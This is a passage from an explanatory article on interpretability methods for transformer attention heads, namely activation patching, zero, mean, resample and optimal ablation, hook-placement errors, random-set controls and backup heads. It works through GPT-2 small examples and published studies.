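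Defenders of patching reply that every ablation compares the head's output with something, and that a matched pair at least specifies which information is missing. A researcher can also use several pairs that differ in different ways, as Wang and colleagues did to separate name from position. Some tests of a specific computation don't need pairs, such as McDougall and colleagues' test of their rule on ordinary web text.

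### The need for a hypothesis

People who developed these methods acknowledge a further limitation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to decide which hypotheses to test, and may miss the real structure if they choose the wrong ones. Ablation's main advantage, by contrast, is that it can score every head without a theory.

Exploration and hypothesis testing can work together. Wang and colleagues patched the path from every head to the output before forming hypotheses about what the important heads did. A wrong hypothesis can also fail in a useful way, as when the failures in the stricter test of L10H7 pointed to related words. Still, passing a test rules out only the rival explanations that predicted a different result, and researchers can't design a test against an explanation they haven't thought of.

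Part of the search for where a model stores a variable can be automated. In distributed alignment search, the researcher names a variable, such as which person received the drink, and uses gradient descent to search for a few directions in the model's activations that represent it. Copying the values along those directions from one run to another should change the output as changing the variable would. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn how many directions to use.

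### Patching a route the model does not use

Searching for directions that change the output can turn up a direction the model doesn't use to do the task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching such a direction can still have the expected effect.

For example, suppose one direction records which name is the answer, at −1 for "Mary" and +1 for "John", but no later layer uses it. A second direction is always 0 on real text, but if it were 1, later layers would lower the logit difference by 4.0. Neither direction affects how the model picks a name on real text.

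Suppose a researcher patches the diagonal between the two directions, copying its value from a "John" sentence into a "Mary" sentence. The sentences differ by 2 along the first direction and 0 along the second. Copying only the diagonal part of that difference adds 1 along each direction, so the second moves from 0 to 1. The logit difference falls from 2.0 to −2.0, and the model answers "John". The patch has used a difference in the first direction, which the rest of the model ignores, to activate the second, which affects the answer but is normally inactive. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal is where the model stores the answer.

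Copying both directions in full would expose the mistake here, because the second direction would stay at 0 and the answer wouldn't change. Makelov and colleagues argue that a changed output isn't enough to show that the model uses the direction, and they examine what further evidence would. They don't conclude that patching directions is unfit for interpretability.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, since the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Even if that is right, the two-direction case shows that the failure is possible, so the extra check is worth making.

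The problem is less serious for most of the experiments on heads described above. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's whole output with its output on another sentence, and Haputhanthri and colleagues did the same with attention maps. Neither study searched for a direction that happens to change the answer, though such swaps can still create combinations that never occur in a normal run, such as one head acting on "Mary" while the rest act on "Anna". In their study of the boxes, Lee and colleagues swapped keys along only a few directions. Their comparison with random directions doesn't rule out a dormant route, because a random direction would be unlikely to activate one. But they chose the directions by comparing keys that matched a query with keys that didn't, and a direction along which keys never vary on real prompts would not have appeared in that comparison.

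## What replaces the missing output

When a researcher ablates a head, later layers still receive something in place of its output, even if only a vector of zeros. An ablation score therefore depends on both the head and the replacement, and researchers disagree about which it mainly reflects. Kadem and Zheng treat the various replacements as versions of a single test. If they are right, the choice of replacement should rarely affect the conclusion.

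### A constant part and a part that varies

*Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's output on a prompt *x* into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[h(x')]$$

The vector *μ* is the head's average output over a set of prompts *D*, and *δ*(*x*) is its output on this prompt minus that average. Researchers often compute a separate average for each token position. The common kinds of ablation all set the gate to 0 in the gate equation and differ in the replacement *r*.

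| Ablation | Replacement *r* | What happens to the two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes both |
| Mean | *μ* | Keeps *μ*, removes *δ*(*x*) |
| Resample | *h*(*x*′), for a random prompt *x*′ from *D* | Keeps *μ*, swaps *δ*(*x*) for *δ*(*x*′) |
| Optimal | The constant *a*\* that does the least harm | Removes both, adds a fitted constant |

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for a head that always writes the same vector. Suppose "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong in every test prompt, and the head's fixed vector raises the logit difference by 2.0. Zeroing the head raises the loss by 0.566 nats, the same score as the head in the running example. Mean ablation replaces the vector with an identical one, so the score is 0. Both scores are accurate, because the model does worse without the vector, but the head doesn't respond to anything in the prompt and a constant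 stored in the weights could replace it.

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, seem to have found heads like this. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. The heads in the middle layer had almost no direct effect on the predictions. To test whether those heads were useful in some other way, Bhargav and Gu replaced their outputs with averages over 1,000 samples, and the model's mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They chose mean ablation because Neel Nanda had argued that zeroing a head that mostly adds a constant can greatly harm the model's performance, even if the head's output doesn't depend on the input. They concluded that these heads act roughly as a constant, but since the error doubled, the part of their output that varies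 with the input may have contributed a little.

But a mean-ablation score of 0 doesn't prove that a head ignores its input. A head that reads "Mary" and copies it would also write the same vector on every prompt in the set above, because "Mary" is always the answer. Mean ablation reveals the copying only if the prompts have different answers. Suppose each name is right half the time, and the copying head adds 2.0 in favor of whichever is right. Its average output then favors neither name, so zero and mean ablation both leave the names tied. Under resample ablation, half the borrowed outputs favor the right name, giving a loss of 0.127 nats, and half favor the wrong one, giving a loss of 2.127 nats.

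| Ablation | Constant head, "Mary" always right | Copying head, "Mary" always right | Copying head, each name right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.566 |
| Resample | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

Resample ablation gives the higher score in the last column because it averages the losses from individual outputs, whereas mean ablation averages the outputs first and then computes one loss. Confident mistakes produce a high loss, so a model that is confidently right half the time and confidently wrong half the time has a higher average loss than one that is undecided.

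### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a score like 1.000 mixes harm from deletion, in which the model loses information it needs, with harm from spoofing, in which the replacement supplies false information. In the example, deletion accounts for 0.566 nats, because the model has no basis for choosing between the names. The other 0.434 comes from replacements that favored the wrong name. Spoofing can also happen when a replacement conflicts with what other heads have written, which can give later layers a combination of inputs that never came up in training.

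Their method, optimal ablation, keeps spoofing to a minimum by searching for the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal prediction, *M*(*x*; *a*) is its prediction with *a* in place of the head's output, and *L* measures how far apart the two predictions are, using KL divergence in the main experiments. The score is the average of *L* at *a*\*. In the three columns above, *a*\* has the same effect as the mean.

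No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower score than the optimal constant, *a*\*. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose the replacement independently of the prompt, so their scores are at least as high as the score for *a*\*. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since *a*\* carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements.

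The mean is the best constant when the rest of the model responds linearly to the head and the loss is a squared distance. Otherwise the mean and the best constant can differ. For example, if "Mary" is the right answer in 80% of prompts, the copying head's average output favors "Mary" by 1.2, while the best constant favors it by 0.99. The gap is small here because only a softmax separates the head from the answer, but it can be much larger in a deep model. There is no formula for the best constant, *a*\*, in such a model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

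They compared the methods on the sentence about the drink, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers in turn. They also included counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement output from the same sentence with different names, much as Wang and colleagues did when patching.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
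| Optimal score as a share of this one (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual scores | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing gave a score about nine times the optimal one. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, most of a typical zero-ablation score comes from the effect of the replacement value. For someone deciding which heads to study, the ranking matters more than the size of the scores. Zero, mean and resample ablation gave average scores within a factor of 1.5 of one another, but zeroing ranked the components noticeably differently from the other methods.

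Resample scores also depend on which prompts the output is borrowed from. The test set for the sentence about the drink has several templates, so the prompt that supplies the output often has different words in nearly every position. Li and Janson also tested prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which all follow one template. Resample ablation did relatively little harm there, they think because the borrowed output conflicts less with the rest of the sentence.

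The choice of replacement can even change whether a circuit proposed as an explanation looks poor or fairly close to the best possible. Li and Janson ablated everything outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand, and compared its loss with that of circuits found by an algorithm. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

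Li and Janson point out that optimal ablation may still leave some spoofing, because a head that normally sends strong, exact information may have no neutral value. The fitted constants may also activate a mechanism that the model didn't previously use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues found heads that start copying names only after the heads that usually do so are ablated, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

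### Where zero and mean ablation disagree, and where they agree

An independent researcher nearly published a finding that depended on what replaced the ablated head's output. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that activated when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. To learn which head drove the feature, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 synthetic prompts of the form A B … A. The table shows how the feature's activation changed for four of the heads.

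| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

The feature seems to depend on the constant part of head 3's output and not on the part that varies between prompts. Head 3 appears to drive the feature in the zero-ablation column, but under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature by more than about 14%, and ablating head 3 slightly strengthened it.

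This doesn't show that head 3 has nothing to do with repetition. The average came from the same synthetic prompts, which all contain a repeated token. If head 3 signals repetition on all of them, some of that signal may survive in the average, as it does for the copying head when "Mary" is always the correct answer. An average over ordinary text would be a better test.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from one person's work on one layer of one model, with artificial prompts and no resample ablation. The author warned against relying on the effect sizes without replication. The autoencoder keeps only the 100 strongest features at each position, so a feature can also disappear because others have grown. The two methods agreed on a second feature, which responded to repeated phrasing and fell by about 30% under both when the author ablated head 6.

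In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found much closer agreement between zero and mean ablation in a larger experiment. They identified circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, then measured accuracy on each task after removing its own circuit or another task's. Across 180 such comparisons, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Removing a circuit also lowered accuracy more than removing a similar random set did, and the difference averaged 0.56 of the original accuracy with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation. Bair and colleagues had likewise found that the two methods reduced performance on word problems by similar amounts.

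Li and Subramani's result is good evidence that conclusions about whole circuits can hold when the replacement changes. It is weaker evidence about single heads, because feed-forward layers made up much of the circuits, including over 90% of those in the two Gemma models. A strong correlation across large sets of components is also compatible with large disagreements about individual components.

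The split into *μ* and *δ* helps explain why both results are possible. When a head's average output is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention. Most of the individual numbers in attention heads' outputs seem to be spread fairly evenly around zero, though a minority are not. The two methods should therefore often agree, and a large disagreement suggests that the model relies on something the head writes regardless of the prompt.

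### Whether zero is a fair replacement

During training, a head in an ordinary transformer never outputs exactly zero on every token, so the later layers haven't been trained to handle that input. The damage from zeroing a head may therefore reflect how badly those layers handle unfamiliar input. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) zeroes heads to compare ordinary models with ones that use only some of their feed-forward parameters on each token. It acknowledges this problem and says that a gentler replacement could in principle reverse the difference it found.

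Li and Janson accept that zeroing distorts the scores, but they think the harm depends on how the later layers respond to the replacement, not on whether it is unfamiliar. The value of one neuron is usually predictable from the others in its layer, so changing one component and leaving the rest alone almost always creates a combination that never occurs naturally, even if the replacement comes from real text. This does no harm if the later layers respond as they would have to the original value, but even an ordinary value can do a lot of harm if it makes the model respond as it would to a different prompt.

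Training with dropout, which switches components off at random, can make zero a fair replacement because the model learns to treat it as a sign of missing information. But Li and Janson point out that this changes the model under study. Dropout encourages the model to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them does. Zero may also be a fairer replacement in models with built-in gates, since the gates often reduce a head's output to a small fraction of its size.

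*Thinking Sparks!* argues that zeroing suits its question, which is how a reasoning model's test scores change when a group of heads stops contributing altogether. Leaving the average in place would remove their contribution only partially. The researchers also found it hard to construct a suitable set of prompts for the average, because math problems and the models' written solutions vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning.

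In a pilot, researchers tried mean ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The score on a set of competition problems fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they replaced the output of five heads they had linked to reasoning or of five they had linked to the model's state before this training. They took this as a sign that mean ablation could barely distinguish the two groups.

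That is a weak reason to prefer zeroing, because the two groups may matter about equally for those problems. When the researchers zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in the same model, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the heads from before the reasoning training. Zeroing did separate the groups, but it made the earlier heads appear more important.

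They also zeroed a third group of heads, which they had identified using trivia questions, and the small model's scores fell to 0 on all four reasoning tests. In a related 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the corresponding group raised the score on one of those tests from 40.0 to 50.0. The small model's scores may have fallen because it depends on what those heads read from the prompt, or because later layers depend on some constant that the heads always supply. Zero ablation alone can't distinguish these explanations, but mean ablation of the same heads would help.

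The defense works for the question the researchers asked. But even an engineer who wants to delete a head permanently can choose what replaces its output. Some pruning methods replace the deleted part with a trained constant, which takes almost no compute. In the constant-head example, that would preserve the whole 0.566 nats.

### Each replacement asks something different

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies that patched or ablated parts of models and found no two the same. They argue that the replacement helps define the task under study. Mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the chosen prompts and keep what the prompts share. Every prompt like the one about the drink calls for a name, so a head's average output over those prompts can still carry the information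 that a name comes next.

According to an online discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that decides to output a name. If they take that decision for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name, they should use mean ablation over similar prompts. One commenter objects in a reply that an average over ordinary web text should work just as well for the first purpose, since "mean ablation" isn't fully defined until someone specifies the dataset.

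The reply is right about the decision to output a name, because most web text doesn't call for one and the average would contain little of that signal. But the two methods still differ for a head that writes the same vector on all text, since averaging over web text would keep that vector and zeroing would remove it. Mean ablation suits a researcher who wants to know what a head contributes by responding to its input, provided the prompts vary in the relevant way, while zero ablation suits one who also wants to count the constant part of the head's output.

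*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, uses mean ablation to choose heads and zero ablation only as a harsher check, which gave more variable results. One set of heads in a Llama model preserved much of the accuracy when the researchers zeroed all the others, yet removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit they had identified. They suggest that keeping a few heads and zeroing the rest can look successful because it also removes heads that were interfering.

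Some findings appear under only one kind of replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits have an advantage on the band of inputs used to find them, which would suggest that the model has specialized circuits for different inputs. Under resample ablation, the advantage was small but statistically significant in every model (*p* of 0.028 or less). Under mean ablation it was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it disappeared, even reversing direction in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the activations substituted from other inputs, not from specialization. However, in some tests zeroing also reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, which would have left little room for an advantage to appear.

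## Errors in the code, the metric and the comparison

An ablation score can be wrong before anyone interprets it, even if the replacement is sensible. The code may overwrite the wrong numbers, the metric may not detect the damage, or the researcher may not know how much damage removing other heads would do. Huang checked for all three problems in GPT-2 small, using zero ablation throughout.

The main task, of a kind induction heads are good at, was to complete a repeated sequence of four common words. For example, the right answer to "river chair music apple. river chair music" is "apple". Huang generated 200 of these prompts, along with 200 sums such as "Q: 7+12=" to test whether heads that mattered for copying also mattered for an unrelated task.

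### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Each head in GPT-2 small averages its values into a vector *z<sub>h</sub>* of 64 numbers. The code lays the 12 vectors of a layer end to end, which makes 768 numbers, and multiplies them all by one output matrix:

$$y = W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Here *W<sub>O</sub>*<sup>(*h*)</sup> is the block of 64 columns that multiplies *z<sub>h</sub>*. Setting *z<sub>h</sub>* to zero before the multiplication removes one term of the sum and leaves the others alone. But *y* also has 768 numbers, so it is easy to zero 64 of them in *y* instead, and the program will run without an error. Each number in *y* is a sum over all the heads:

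$$y_k = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \left(W_O^{(h)} z_h\right)_k$$

Zeroing 64 of these numbers deletes a small part of every head's output in the layer and leaves in place the other 704 numbers from the head it was supposed to remove.

Suppose a layer has two heads, *y* has two numbers, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the sum of those numbers. Head A writes (1, 1), which adds 2.0 to the difference, as in the running example. Head B writes (−3, 3), which adds nothing. The table shows how much the loss rises under each method.

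| Head | Zeroed before the projection | Zeroed after the projection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.566 nats | −0.109 nats |
| B | 0 | 2.000 nats |

The second method makes the useful head look slightly harmful and the irrelevant one look vital.

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a function that runs when the model reaches a chosen component. The hook belongs on the input to the output projection, and a hook on the output of the whole attention block runs too late. Huang found the late hook while auditing existing code, then scored all 144 heads both ways. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. The correlation is the stronger evidence, since two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have no top-five heads in common about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001.

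The correct method also works in newer models where several heads share keys and values, because each head still has its own block of the output matrix, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains. That study zeroes a head at every position in the text, since what the head writes at an early position can reach the answer through later layers. Alam (2026) tried to reproduce a method for finding heads responsible for social bias, and reports in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* that zeroing heads only at the last position of the prompt removed almost nothing.

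In one of Alam's early runs, the hooks had detached without raising an error, so the results looked like those of heads that don't matter. Alam then required every ablation to change the model's next-token probabilities by a minimum amount before counting its result. This check catches a hook that does nothing, but not one in the wrong place, which also changes the probabilities. Huang's code therefore tests that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's slice of the projection's input, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

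### Damage that accuracy misses

GPT-2 small got 0% of the sums right, so no ablation could lower its score, even if the ablated head had been making the right answers more likely. On the copying task it got 99.5% right. Accuracy can fall from there, but only when an ablation makes some other word more likely than the right one. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. An ablation that lowered the average by 0.412 nats would reduce that probability to about 29%, and the right word could easily still be the most likely one.

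The same thing can happen with the head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference, depending on the logits the rest of the model gives the two names.

| Logit difference without the head | Logit difference with it | Effect of removal on the answer | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | −3.0 | Wrong before and after | 1.958 |
| −1.0 | 1.0 | Right becomes wrong | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Right before and after | 0.395 |
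| 6.0 | 8.0 | Right before and after | 0.002 |

The removal lowers the logit difference by 2.0 in every row but changes accuracy in only one. Huang therefore selected and tested heads by log-probability, which changed measurably on both tasks. Log-probability also has a ceiling, as the last row shows, but it matters only when the model is almost certain of the answer.

But a logit difference compares only two words. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied four models that complete the sentence about the drink with "John", the repeated name, early in training. Replacing the output of certain heads with an average raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" in all four. The difference could rise just because "John" became less likely, while an unrelated name overtook both. When they compared "Mary" with the stronger of "John" and an unrelated name, the improvement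 was statistically clear in only two models.

Damage to a model can also look like improvement on a metric. Alam asked models to choose between two social groups and measured how often they picked one when they could have declined. After one ablation, a Llama model's rate of unfair answers appeared to drop by 0.127, but 31% of its answers had become impossible to classify, so Alam discarded the result.

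### Testing heads on examples that did not select them

Suppose none of the 144 heads has any effect, and each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five highest scores would still average about 0.11 nats, because choosing the highest scores favors heads with large positive errors. On new examples, the same five heads would average about zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, describes the simplest remedy, which is to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure it with the other. Each step then uses a smaller sample, so the choice is less reliable and the final estimate less precise.

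Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before scoring any heads, then used the first half to select the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word. On the second half, removing one of these heads lowered that log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), so the effect is not due to lucky selection.

Both halves came from the same template, though, so this shows that the heads matter for new words in the same kind of sequence. In a harder test, Dahiya and Blondin chose heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second, and then froze the choice. The final prompts used different names and sentence templates from those used to compute the replacement outputs. For confidence intervals, they resampled whole templates before individual prompts, because prompts from the same template are not independent.

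### Random heads as a comparison

To learn whether 0.412 nats is a lot, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effects were mostly between −0.033 and 0.113 nats, and none reached 0.412. A second control drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five, leaving out the selected heads themselves. Matching by layer matters here because four of the five were in the first two layers. The layer-matched sets averaged 0.051 nats, and again none reached 0.412. The *p*-value is

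$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

where *B* is the number of random sets and *k* is how many of them did at least as much damage as the selected heads. With *k* = 0 and *B* = 1,000, it is about 0.001.

This test is easier to pass than it looks. The five heads were the top five of 144, and the ranking barely changed on the second half, so random sets had almost no chance of beating them. Passing does show that heads differ reliably in how much they matter for the task. Huang also computed the random sets' scores by averaging those of heads removed one at a time, which took no extra computation but doesn't measure the effect of removing five heads at once.

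The sums were a more demanding test. Removing one of the five heads did 0.139 nats more damage to copying than to the sums, where the damage was about 0.27 nats. For random sets the difference between the two tasks averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied enough to give a *p*-value of 0.078. Huang then committed to reporting the result of one more run, whatever it was, and repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task. Removing the selected heads still damaged copying far more than removing random ones, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the *p*-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, with a *p*-value of 0.001.

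There is good evidence that these heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but little evidence that their effect is specific to copying. The sums are not an ideal comparison, because the model can't do them. They can show that a head affects the probability of the right answer to an unrelated question, but not that the model needs that head for another ability.

### A single random set can mislead

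Many studies compare their chosen heads with only one random set. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how misleading this can be. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, they used 12 versions of an attention score to choose sets of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. In one test, they forced each set to attend to the region showing the right answer, then to a region showing a wrong one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer differed between the two.

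The best of the 12 chosen sets of heads scored 0.173, while random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84. With only one random set for comparison, the result could have looked like a striking success if that set had scored −0.34, or a complete failure if it had scored 0.84. None of the 12 chosen sets stood out when compared with 20 random sets each. Two earlier studies of such heads, one of which used this kind of steering, had each relied on a single random set.

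When Kadir and Sonntag instead stopped the heads from attending to the image, the random sets barely varied, and nearly all scored close to zero. The two best sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, more than 17 standard deviations above the random average. A single random set would have been a decent comparison for this test but useless for the other, and nobody could have known that without drawing many. The number of draws also limits how low the *p*-value can go. With 20 random sets the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, which is not significant after correcting for testing 12 sets of heads, so Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for the two best sets.

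Random sets of heads can vary just as much under ordinary ablation. Alam zeroed ten random sets per model and got rates of unfair answers from 0.641 to 1.000, while the two intact models had rates of 0.762 and 0.708. None of the heads chosen for their link to bias reduced the rate when removed. This could mean that the method can't detect anything, so Alam also ran a positive control. Removing heads chosen in the same way from the fair answers, which were mostly refusals to pick a group, reliably destroyed the models' tendency to refuse.

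Comparing an ablation with the removal of random heads can reverse the conclusion. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, removed 800 heads from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing those that attend most to the odd one out in a sequence. Accuracy at completing patterns fell from 71.5% to 63.5%, which on its own suggests that the heads help. But removing 800 random heads typically lowered accuracy to below 50%, so the model depended less on the chosen heads than on a typical random set.

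It helps to measure how ablating both the chosen heads and the random heads affects something besides the target task. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing four chosen first-layer heads lowered accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151, while zeroing four others from the same layer left it at 0.847. The two ablations raised the model's ordinary language-modeling loss by similar amounts, from 1.706 to 1.823 for the chosen heads and 1.802 for the others. The difference in accuracy was therefore not just due to the chosen heads being more important to the model in general.

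### The five heads are not the known induction heads

Huang selected heads L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0, counting both layers and heads from zero. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads are known for, but published inspections of GPT-2 small identify other heads as induction heads. Wang and colleagues tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens and found that L5H5 and L6H9 behave like induction heads. They describe L5H8 and L5H9 as fuzzier versions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which reports a rougher inspection of all 144 heads, lists L5H1, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 as induction heads and L7H2 as a non-standard one. A replication note published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also finds that the likely induction heads of GPT-2 models are mostly in the middle layers or later.

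None of Huang's five heads is on these lists. Three of them are in the first layer, where no earlier head can supply the information about previous tokens that an induction head uses. L0H10 is the most closely connected to repetition. Wang and colleagues found that it attends mainly to the current token, but also to an earlier occurrence when that token is a repeated name. It didn't attend to earlier occurrences on random tokens.

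Huang doesn't claim that the five heads compute induction, and says that claim would need other evidence, such as activation patching. The first-layer heads might matter because later layers need their output for almost any task, which would fit the damage to the sums. The known induction heads may have missed the top five because several of them do similar work, so removing one has little effect.

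### A procedure for a basic ablation

The checks add little work for a small model. Huang's whole GPT-2 experiment took 199 seconds on an ordinary computer processor. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a target task and a second task that the model can also do. Split the target prompts in two before scoring any head, with different templates in each part if possible.
2. Put the hook on the input to the output projection, at every position. On one prompt, check that the layer's output changes by exactly *W<sub>O</sub>*<sup>(*h*)</sup>*z<sub>h</sub>* and that removing the hook restores it.
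3. Measure the intact model's accuracy and log-probability. If accuracy is near 0% or 100%, use log-probability, or the logit difference if the model is almost certain of its answers.
4. Ablate every head on the first part of the data, select the top few, and don't change the selection afterward.
5. Measure the selected heads on the second part. Read some of the model's output to make sure that it still makes sense.
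6. Do the same with many random sets of the same size from the same layers, and report where the selected heads fall among them. If the selected heads are removed together, remove each random set together as well.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on the second task, and compare the difference between the tasks with the same difference for the random sets.
8. If the result is borderline, decide on a larger sample, run it once and report it either way.

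## Whether a small effect means the head does nothing

An ablation can pass every check in that procedure and still give a score near zero for a head the model uses, because other heads may be able to perform the same function.

Suppose two heads, A and B, can each supply the logit difference of 2.0 that puts "Mary" ahead of "John". Removing either head alone leaves the logit difference at 2.0 and the loss at 0.127 nats, so each head has a measured effect of 0. Removing both ties the names and raises the loss by 0.566 nats. Someone who removed heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

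Two different arrangements give these scores. The heads may be redundant in the intact model. For example, both might write a signal that the answer is "Mary", and a later layer might raise the logit difference by 2.0 if at least one such signal is present. Alternatively, B may be a backup, which writes nothing as long as A is working and takes over when A's output is missing. A researcher can find out which by removing A while freezing B at its output from the intact run.

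| Intervention | Logit difference if A and B are redundant | Logit difference if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Remove B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, freeze B | 2.0 | 0 |

Only the backup changes its behavior in response to the ablation. Researchers call this self-repair, though they often use the term for anything downstream that offsets the damage.

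### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads by accident. After identifying the three name movers in GPT-2 small, they removed all three together to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the model without those heads. They called the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer "backup name movers".

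Most of these backup heads were already active before the name movers were removed. Wang and colleagues found that four of them already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. About a third of the backups' contribution after the removal was therefore already present before it.

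One of the backup heads, L10H10, can become a regular name mover with further training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on sentences like the one about the drink, and this head's direct contribution grew from 0.4 to 1.8. Several of the backup heads look more like weaker name movers than spare parts, and they write more when the stronger name movers are missing.

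Redundancy also makes it hard to tell whether an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, each able to produce the answer alone. An explanation that includes only one circuit reproduces the model's behavior perfectly, but it fails when that circuit is removed, because the model can still use the other. They therefore compare an explanation with the full model after removing the same heads from both. They also measure each head's effect after removing a suitable set of other heads. By this measure, every head in their circuit accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference.

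### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because of dropout during its training. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect on the answer's logit was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also disrupts later layers that use its output.

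To see where the difference came from, they compared the direct effect (*DE*) of every later component before and after ablating layer *m*, and added up the changes:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l \text{ after } m} \left( DE_l^{\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}} \right)$$

Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more to the answer than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer and now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the feed-forward layers.

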